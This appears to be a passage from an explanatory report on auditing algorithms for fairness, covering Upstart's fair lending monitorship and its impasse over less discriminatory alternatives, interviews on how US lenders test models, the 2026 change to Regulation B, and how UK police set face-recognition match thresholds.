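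Upstart changed the model before any outside testing began. It dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also began to measure each minority-serving college against the average for such colleges. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 then counts as 10% above average, the same as a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000. Upstart made this adjustment only for colleges where one minority group makes up at least 80% of students, although the federal threshold for a Hispanic-serving college is 25%. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

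### What the agreement allowed

Upstart, SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, signed the agreement on December 1, 2020. Upstart denied any wrongdoing. Under LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), the monitor, Relman Colfax, chose the tests. It had to consult the parties first but did not need their consent. Upstart had to supply representative loan data and whatever else the tests required, but it could withhold source code and details of its algorithms beyond what the monitor judged reasonably necessary.

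*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second report by the monitor, Relman Colfax, describes how the monitor's technical consultants built a facsimile of the model and used it to search for fairer versions. They then retrained the promising ones inside Upstart's own systems to check that the results held. In the first tests for proxies, they saw generic labels in place of most variables' names. This arrangement comes close to the "de facto white-box" access described earlier, since the monitor could experiment with retraining without taking the original model away. The safeguards for confidential data made the work slow and much more laborious than the same tests would have been inside a company.

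Upstart paid for the monitoring, up to $1.75 million. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. But if costs passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties had to negotiate savings, which could include fewer reports. The agreement called for a report every four months for two years, each with a public summary. The monitor published four reports, in April and November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

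The parties could comment on drafts, and the monitor had the final say on what changed. But it could not publish Upstart's specific test results or commercially sensitive information, so the public reports never give the exact adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants and disclose only that it was below 0.90.

On paper, the recommendations were binding, because Upstart promised to adopt them within a commercially reasonable time. In return, LDF and SBPC promised not to sue Upstart over its lending platform while the agreement lasted. They also promised not to disparage any "no-action letter" about the model from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Upstart had held such a letter since 2017. According to the CFPB (2020), its staff said in that letter that they had no present intention to recommend action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The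 day before the parties signed the agreement, the bureau answered Upstart's request for a new letter.

If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and were then free to sue over the model. No party could ask a court to enforce the agreement, except through an injunction to protect confidential drafts and reports. The groups therefore could not use the agreement to force Upstart to narrow a racial gap.

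### Looking for proxies

An applicant to Upstart must first meet the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank, such as a credit score. The model then predicts the chance of default and the chance of early repayment, which costs the loan's holder some of the expected interest. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart declines the applicant. The threshold is therefore a price ceiling set by the banks, none of which signed the agreement.

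The monitor tested whether the model used proxies for protected attributes and whether its results differed between groups. Race was not among the model's inputs, but another variable could serve as a close proxy for it. Lawyers often use "proxy" to mean a variable that helps a model solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected attribute. To look for proxies, the monitor built simpler models to predict each borrower's group from Upstart's inputs. It scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most members of a group without wrongly including many others.

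| Group to predict | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The inputs predicted race and sex only a little better than guessing, and no single variable stood out. They predicted age much better. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the variables most closely tied to age. Those variables still improved the model's predictions, so their value did not come only from indicating a borrower's age. Upstart nevertheless agreed to further reduce the precision of some of them, for instance by treating all graduation years before a certain point alike.

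The monitor found no evidence of close proxies, but it could not rule them out. A machine-learning model combines its inputs in ways its builders never specify. A person's college and the purpose of the loan might together predict race even if neither does alone, and the test could not detect combinations formed inside Upstart's model. The random forest, which joins many decision trees, also combines inputs, so its low score for race is somewhat reassuring, but its combinations are not the ones Upstart's model forms. The race labels were BISG estimates from surnames and addresses, and errors in them could make race look harder to predict than it is.

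### The gap in approvals

The monitor found that Black applicants had an AIR below 0.90 compared with white applicants in the first quarter of 2021, and again in later data up to early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their AIR was above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants got somewhat higher interest rates on average, though none of these gaps reached the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations.

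The monitor used the price ceiling of one large partner bank, which had the most permissive limit. It noted that a bank with a lower ceiling might refuse more people and show a larger gap in approvals than the one it measured.

The monitor did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. It reasoned that a credit factor that predicts repayment well can still have a less harmful substitute, and that an analyst who adjusts for that factor will never look for one. It also stressed that racial gaps in approvals are common in credit models and do not prove a violation. Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

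### What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

Under the disparate impact test described earlier, a gap like this raises the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) would also serve the lender's legitimate business need. In court, the lender has to prove the need, and the plaintiff has to show that such an alternative exists.

Almost any alternative will be slightly less accurate, because the lender has already tuned its own model for accuracy. So the answer depends on how much accuracy a lender must give up. The law is vague about that, and none of the following standards includes a number. Before the 2026 change to federal lending rules, the test in the commentary on Regulation B was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Guidance for federal bank examiners used the phrase "approximately equally effective". Some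 courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, but the federal housing department rejected that wording for housing cases in 2013.

The monitor looked for alternatives by dropping different combinations of variables from the model and retuning it each time. It set five conditions for recommending one:

1. The alternative must not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model, the baseline.
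2. It must pass the ordinary checks that a lender would apply to any new model.
3. It must not create a significant gap for another protected group. If it raised the AIR for Black applicants from 0.80 but pushed the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90, the monitor would reject it.
4. It must not worsen a significant gap that another group already faces.
5. It must not predict risk much less accurately for another protected group.

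The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidates. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment, and lower scores are better.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
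| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group's AIR to at least 0.90, but the monitor considered its loss of accuracy too large, and the model would also have missed more people who went on to default. Model 2 predicted default as well as the baseline did, which largely addresses the worry that a fairer model would lend to people who cannot afford to repay. Its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment.

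Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have directly increased its income, while its partners stood to lose profit. The profit estimates assume that the baseline's predictions were exactly right, but the monitor knew that the baseline predicted too many defaults.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Model 2 was a variation on a model no longer in use. The monitor also had not yet checked Model 2 against the fifth condition. It instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models. An owner that updates its model often can unintentionally outpace an outside monitor, especially when confidentiality rules slow the monitor down.

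### Two ways to compare the same two models

This recommendation led to the impasse. Both sides agreed that an alternative should not perform meaningfully worse than the baseline, but disagreed about how to tell whether one did.

Upstart estimates a model's error by dividing its past loans into equal parts, called folds, and testing the model on each fold after training it on the others. The error varies from fold to fold, so the average is uncertain. Using five folds, the monitor calculated that the average would fall within 10 points of Upstart's reported figure about 68% of the time. It called this range the uncertainty interval and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell inside it. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it put the baseline into use.

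Upstart compares the two models directly. It trains and tests both on the same folds, subtracts one model's error from the other's on each fold, and checks whether the average difference could be due to chance. The invented numbers below show how the two methods can disagree.

| Fold | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
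| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 534 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline's errors across the five folds have a standard deviation of 22.4. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10, so the uncertainty interval runs from 490 to 510. The alternative averages 505, which is within that interval, so it passes the monitor's test.

The differences vary much less, with a standard deviation of 1 and a standard error of about 0.45. Their average of 5 is about eleven standard errors above zero, far too much to put down to chance. The alternative is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method, so it fails.

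Both calculations are correct. Some folds hold borrowers who are hard for any model to predict, which raises both models' errors. Upstart's method subtracts one model's error from the other's within each fold, which removes this shared variation and makes very small differences detectable. The monitor keeps the variation in because it wants to know whether the difference is large compared with the changes in error that a lender faces anyway.

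### The arguments on each side

Upstart's main argument was commercial. A traditional bank may tolerate a slightly less accurate model, but Upstart depends on banks and investors who buy its loans because they trust its predictions, and who can take their money elsewhere. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker for *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that bank regulators had also given no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. He recalled the careless lending that led to the subprime mortgage crisis. This argument has less force against Model 2, which predicted default as well as the baseline.

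Upstart also argued that the uncertainty interval was statistically unsound, and the example shows why one might agree. An alternative that is 5 points worse on every fold will lose investors those 5 points in good years and bad. The interval also depends on how much data the tester uses. With the 15 folds that Upstart uses, the monitor calculated an interval of about 5 points, though it thought this too narrow because the folds overlapped. Model 2, with a loss of 4.8 points, would only just have passed. A lender with less certain measurements would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy, which seems odd.

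The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to matter. To test this, it trained a baseline and a fairer model on loans made before December 2018 and tried both on loans from early 2019. The fairer model had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period, but it was only 0.4 points worse on the later loans and did better on two of five subsets. This supports the monitor's view that changes in the economy can outweigh a small difference measured in development. But the monitor ran only one experiment, on a simplified version of Upstart's model, and it had used information from the later loans in choosing the fairer model's variables.

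The monitor also noted that some other lenders accept a fall of up to 5% in their accuracy measure before rebuilding a model, and that they apply the same tolerance to fairer alternatives. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, told American Banker that you are "probably kidding yourself" if you treat a half-percent difference in development as the line between profit and loss. Upstart usually doesn't replace a model for an improvement of less than one point, because an update has costs. This practice might justify ignoring a loss of one point, but not a loss of 4.8 points.

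The monitor's most serious concern was that under Upstart's standard, a lender could search carefully before every update and almost never adopt a fairer model, because any alternative would have to match a baseline the lender had already tuned for accuracy. The fourth report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warns that such testing could become "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require equal accuracy, but thought another court might require a lender to accept a larger loss of accuracy than the monitor had proposed. It knew of no case that had settled the question for a model like this one.

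Upstart declined the recommendation, and the parties could not agree on another standard. A compromise might have used Upstart's more precise comparison and set a limit on the acceptable loss, such as 3 points. But somebody would still have had to choose the limit and decide how much profit a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants.

### What Upstart adopted

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It improved the disparate impact tests it runs before each update and began using the monitor's test for proxies. It searches for alternatives whenever a group's AIR falls below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant, and it applies the monitor's other conditions when choosing among them.

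Upstart also developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, which the previous section described. It considered this method better than a more traditional search and told the monitor that it was efficient and effective at reducing gaps. But, citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use it for disparate impact only when a group's AIR fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use the traditional search unless the model was also overestimating that group's risk of default. The monitor recommended using the new method whenever the AIR fell below 0.90. It never validated the method, because the parties had reached their impasse and the monitorship was ending.

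Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which federal law allows for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. It would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, and each partner bank could have chosen whether to take part. The monitor and the two groups declined to endorse the proposal. The program could have helped some borrowers without changing the model's predictions, but it would have left the disagreement about alternatives unresolved.

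### What is known about the gap since

When the monitorship ended, the parties issued a joint statement, published by Upstart (2024). In it, Hoopes wrote that the monitor had confirmed that the model caused no gaps in pricing and that none of its variables pointed to a protected attribute such as race or age. But the monitor had found price differences, though these were too small to meet its threshold, and had said that it could not rule out proxies for protected attributes. Hoopes also wrote that Upstart's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's recommendations, but the monitor had not verified that.

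Later in 2024, Upstart told American Banker that its model approved 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model, at interest rates 36% lower. For Hispanic applicants, the figures were 123% more approvals and rates 37% lower. If these figures are right, many people have gained access to cheaper credit. But the figures compare Upstart with another model rather than Black applicants with white ones, which is the weakness the senators pointed out in 2020. If a traditional model approved 20% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, Upstart's model could approve 43% and 65%, and the AIR would still be about two-thirds.

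The monitorship changed how Upstart tests its model and gave other lenders a detailed public example of how to test theirs, which some companies have used to improve their own programmes. But the monitor never confirmed that the gap for Black applicants had narrowed, and the agreement gave it no power to require a fairer model. The two groups' promise not to sue ended with the agreement. But to win a case over Model 2 or a similar alternative, they would have to persuade a court to accept some loss of accuracy, and the monitor had conceded that a court might refuse.

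## Separate modelling and fairness teams inside US lenders

Few lenders have an outside monitor like Upstart's. Most rely on their own staff to test their models, and until recently outsiders knew little about how that works. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build, test or supervise lending models, or sell services to lenders. They found that many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for discrimination, and leave the final decision to business executives.

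### Who took part

The researchers approached more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals. The 35 who took part came from dozens of organisations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for third parties such as vendors, seven were lawyers and seven were regulators. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the researchers promised not to identify participants or their employers.

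Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and how the people who work with it explain it, but not how common it is. About two-thirds of those approached did not take part, and those who did may care more about fairness than their colleagues. No interviewee came from a smaller lender or a state regulator. The researchers did not recruit business executives as a group, so most accounts of executives' decisions come from people whose advice the executives could reject. The interviews predate the 2026 changes to federal lending rules.

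### Who builds, who tests and who decides

Suppose our bank builds its own scoring model. Its modelling team, which banks call the "first line of defence", chooses the variables and trains the model. A separate fair lending team, the "second line", tests it. Usually only the second team can see data on protected attributes. For race, those data are mostly BISG estimates.

The fair lending team starts with the variables. Some lenders keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of variables that need more analysis and a green list of variables with a clear link to credit. If the model approves or prices loans, the team then measures the gaps between groups, often with the adverse impact ratio (AIR). One lender instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and rated the model low risk if it did not make the difference worse. This test is closer to a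 calibration check, and our bank could pass it with an AIR of 0.75.

If the gap is too large, the fair lending team looks for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) or asks the modellers for a change. At some lenders the modellers may not see the test results either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers "would just be told to change the model" and would not learn what was wrong with it. An executive then decides which version to use. The same engineer said the lender's policy allowed an executive to decide that a fairer model was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

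### Reasons for the wall, and what it costs

Lenders separate the teams because they fear claims of disparate treatment. A modeller who has never seen an applicant's race cannot easily put it into the model, and the lender can say so in court. Many lenders also read the law as barring anyone from using protected attributes at any point in building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but the fear affects lenders' decisions whether or not it is justified.

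Separating the teams makes models slower to fix. Suppose the fair lending team finds an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75 and asks for another version. The modellers remove a variable they suspect and retrain the model, but the AIR is now 0.74. They learn only that they must try again. One engineer described testing across a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, but the modellers cannot see whether a change that helps one group has hurt another. A lawyer said modellers need a lot of time to explain a complex model well enough for another team to test it. The engineer who described the matrix left a job partly because of the separation.

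It also leaves better methods unused. Most participants said they mainly reduce a gap through "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model, measure the gap, then put the variable back and try the next. With 20 variables, this produces only 20 alternatives. If two variables carry much the same information, dropping either lets the model rely more on the other, and the gap may hardly change. Trying every pair would take another 190 models, and trying every combination would take about a million. Several participants said drop-one no longer works for complex models.

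Some lenders have gone much further. One firm's engineers searched many alternative designs and used group data only to measure the results of each finished model. The firm's lawyers accepted this because the data never entered the training. Another engineer's team used a method based on adversarial networks and found it "way more impactful" than drop-one. A few firms now let one team build the most accurate model it can and only then test it for disparities. They all faced the same law, so the separation between teams reflects each lender's willingness to take legal risk at least as much as any clear legal requirement.

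### How repeated tests can reveal race

One lender built an automatic bias estimator to let its modellers measure a model's disparities without giving them data on race. The lender capped the number of runs because, its lawyer explained, somebody who ran 150 versions could get at the demographic information in a "backhanded way".

In a hypothetical example, the estimator uses a test file of 200 Black and 800 white applicants and returns only the AIR. A modeller submits a model, adds a rule that changes one applicant's result from refusal to approval, and resubmits the model.

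| | First run | Second run, if the applicant is Black | Second run, if the applicant is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 90 of 200 | 91 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| White applicants approved | 480 of 800 | 480 of 800 | 481 of 800 |
| AIR | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.748 |

The ratio rises if the applicant is Black and falls if the applicant is white, so two runs reveal one applicant's race, or the lender's estimate of it, and each further run can reveal another applicant's.

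A modeller can cause the legal problem without seeing any applicant's race. Someone who makes small random changes and keeps those that raise the ratio will, after 150 runs, have used race to shape the model. The model may also be less fair than it looks, because a model chosen for its ratio on one test file can have a lower ratio on new applicants.

A cap limits both problems, but also the honest search for a fairer model. Some participants described searches that covered thousands of candidates. A lender could instead use a larger test file and round the results, which would hide the effect of any single applicant. This would do more to protect individuals' data than to address the legal concern, because a modeller could still use the rounded ratio to guide changes to the model.

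### How much accuracy a lender will give up

The dispute that ended Upstart's monitorship also arises inside lenders, where staff usually settle it case by case. One person who worked with several lenders called it "the source of half of my misery in life". Some firms accept a fairer model if its performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's. A former regulator had seen several firms that would accept no loss of performance.

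Many lenders measure a model's performance by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below any one score. If 70% of defaulters but only 20% of repayers score below 0.60, and no other score separates them better, the KS is 0.50. A participant who worked as both a lawyer and an outside adviser described modellers whose baseline model had a KS of 0.50 and who rejected alternative models at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 alike.

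The same participant complained that lenders tolerate larger performance losses from drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as borrowers and the economy change. A lender may let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining the model. With a 5% tolerance, a model that starts at a KS of 0.50 can stay in use until it reaches 0.475. The alternatives at 0.49 and 0.48 would both start above that level.

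Upstart's monitor made a similar comparison, which is a good answer to anyone who calls a loss of 0.01 intolerable but does not prove that lenders should accept it. Lenders tolerate drift because retraining costs money, but choosing between two new models adds little cost. The fairer model will also drift, so the losses add up. If it starts at 0.48 and loses 5%, it ends at about 0.456.

Several participants wanted regulators to name an acceptable loss. Without one, a lender can search for alternatives mainly to show that it searched. Lenders often prepare a memo for examiners that lists any viable alternatives and explains why the lender did not adopt them. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because the firm was not sure what it would change. Another participant, who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator, saw a big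 difference between lenders that need to show they are trying and lenders that want to find a better model.

### When the model comes from a vendor

Black and colleagues note that fair lending law applies to institutions that provide credit, but not to companies that sell credit scores. A bank that buys a score cannot order the seller to change it, and the seller has no duty under this law to look for a fairer version. The bank can run a drop-one test on its own model, but it has to keep or drop the vendor's score whole because it cannot remove individual inputs from it.

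Bank supervisors address purchased models, though their concern is financial risk. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies acknowledge that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to have its own staff or an outside party validate the product. They also expect the bank to keep checking afterward that the model is accurate and still suits its purpose.

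A bank can partly validate a vendor's model without seeing inside it. It can check whether about 81% of the borrowers who scored 0.81 repaid, or compare the vendor's scores with those of another model. The agencies say a bank can use such analysis to support an "overlay or adjustment to model output", so they don't object in principle to correcting a vendor's scores from outside. But they define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could thoroughly validate a score for that risk without ever comparing approval rates by race.

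The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Those experts can persuade the bank to stop using a vendor's model or to adjust its scores, but only the vendor can rebuild the model.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues. A bank that wants to examine the internal workings of a vendor's model therefore has to negotiate access in its contract, with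 little help from its supervisor.

### What the 2026 rule changed

Five days later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, reprints the old and new wording. Regulation B used to state that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for one. A lender can still break the rule by designing or applying a neutral variable as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a group.

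Regulation B therefore still gives a fair lending team a basis for reviewing variables, but no longer for measuring gaps or searching for alternatives. The rule may also reinforce the separation between modelling and fairness teams, because the CFPB regards considering protected attributes when developing lending policies as contrary to the Act's purposes. The rule also barred lenders from basing special purpose credit programs on race, colour, national origin or sex.

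Before the rule, the CFPB had already said in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. This change may matter more than the rule's new wording, because participants said they worried more about examinations than about private lawsuits. One lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, presumably because a lender that finds a gap and doesn't fix it has produced evidence against itself. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the bureau expects lenders to save on monitoring and litigation but lacks the data to estimate how much. The bureau also accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

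### What remains for courts and states

The CFPB can rewrite its regulation, but courts decide what ECOA means. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, whereas the CFPB maintained that no court had specifically ruled on the question. Both could be right if judges have let such claims go ahead without having to decide whether ECOA allows them.

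The first lawsuit against the rule, filed in Washington on May 27, 2026, may force a decision. The plaintiffs are two non-profit groups and two companies: SolasAI, a software developer, and BLDS, which does statistical analysis for clients including financial institutions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the loser to appeal and the case ultimately to reach the Supreme Court.

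The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate-impact claims. Repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore still has reason to test it, even if federal examiners no longer ask for the results.

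## British police and the match threshold of a bought face-recognition system

Police chiefs in the United Kingdom raised the match threshold of a bought face-recognition system in autumn 2024, after tests showed it wrongly picked out members of some groups far more often than others. The higher threshold greatly reduced the problem, but it also gave detectives far fewer possible suspects, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

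### Who owns, runs and tests the system

Cognitec owns the software, FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought it for the Police National Database, an intelligence system that police forces across the United Kingdom share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches a month. They search about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people they have detained, including people who are never convicted.

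The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, ordered the changes to the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, audited the system. It needed only black-box access, because it tested the system by submitting photographs and recording the scores. The Home Office, which had bought the software, commissioned the test and later published it, so it also controlled when the public saw the results.

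### From similarity scores to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with those in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns the best matches as a list of candidates. The user can set the maximum length of the list and the threshold score a face must pass to appear on it.

Without a threshold, a search nearly always returns somebody. Suppose the five most similar faces score 0.91, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.71. The operator sees all five with a threshold of 0.70, two with 0.80 and one with 0.90. If police have never photographed the person in the probe image, all five faces belong to other people.

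A trained operator compares the candidates by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out that a false match directly affects somebody in the database who looks similar and may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image.

### The laboratory's test

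The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets for a 2022 study of another company's software. Some of the pictures were posed like custody photographs, and the rest were selfies and other phone and camera shots. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and of white, Asian and Black people.

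In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any face returned was an error. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

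With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It did almost as well at most of the thresholds the laboratory tried.

| True positive rate at a threshold of | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 92.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
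| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The groups differed much more in searches for people who were not there. At a threshold of 0.90, the false positive rate rounded to zero for every group, but gaps opened at lower thresholds.

| False positive rate at a threshold of | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men | Black women | Black men |
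|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 41.7% | 23.2% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong face in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Black women had by far the highest rate. Most wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the people wrongly returned were mainly other Black women in the database.

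At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers is about 140 times the rate for white volunteers, but that ratio is unreliable because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself. The ratio can also be misleading, because it grows from about 4 to about 140 between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, while the difference between the two rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to five. A higher threshold makes the remaining errors more lopsided, but far fewer people of any group appear on a list by mistake.

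The test used similar numbers of probe images from each group, which real investigations do not. The laboratory recalculated the results as if the probe images had the same mix of groups as police arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those faces.

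### A month at a higher threshold

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used NPCC documents to show how the police responded to the laboratory's findings. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to return wrong faces for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold for every search, not a separate one for each group. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the next month the NPCC dropped the higher threshold.

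Those percentages count searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so they don't show how many offenders the police failed to identify. The laboratory's test allows a rough estimate. At a threshold of 0.90, the system still found 92% of the people in the database. If it did as well on real images at the NPCC's higher threshold, at most 15 in every 100 searches were for somebody in the database, because 92% of 15 is about 14. In that case, at least 41 of the 56 searches that had previously returned a possible match had returned only wrong faces.

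But real images are often blurred or taken from a bad angle, and may score lower than the laboratory's photographs. If so, the higher threshold would also have removed many correct matches, as the forces feared. It probably removed both correct and incorrect matches, and the police would have had to check the lost matches to learn how many were correct.

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this late notice "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The public learned of the reversal from Wilding and Boffey about a week after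 the report came out.

The Home Office and NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now used. The Home Office did say that, at the police's setting, when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower come close to that rate. By contrast, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government record of face-recognition cameras at Holyhead, lists a threshold of 0.64 for each deployment.

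### The case for the lower threshold, and the reply

The police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could harm them, and said the decision "was not taken lightly", DESIblitz reported. An operator who notices a wrong candidate loses a few minutes, but a missing candidate may leave a violent offender unidentified. It can therefore make sense to accept many wrong faces for each right one, provided that officers reliably reject the wrong ones. The NPCC reissued its training and guidance for that purpose. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

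Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He asked whether the technology is useful only if users accept racial and gender bias. According to DIGIT, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". The number of people police have questioned after a wrong match is unknown.

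Human checking is a weaker safeguard against the bias than the police suggest. The software's mistakes mostly involve faces that look alike, which people also find hard to tell apart. If officers rejected 95% of the wrong faces in every group, the error rates at a threshold of 0.80 would fall to about 0.28% for Black people and 0.002% for white people, but the ratio between them would not change. The laboratory did not test human checks, so its report offers no evidence that they reduce the disparity.

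### Why a threshold does not carry over to another product

A threshold of 0.80 has no fixed meaning outside Cognitec's software, because each company chooses its own scale for similarity scores. Unlike a calibrated credit score, a similarity score need not be a probability. If Cognitec squared all its scores, candidates would stay in the same order, but a score of 0.80 would become 0.64. A police force that kept its threshold at 0.80 would then reject every pair that used to score below about 0.89.

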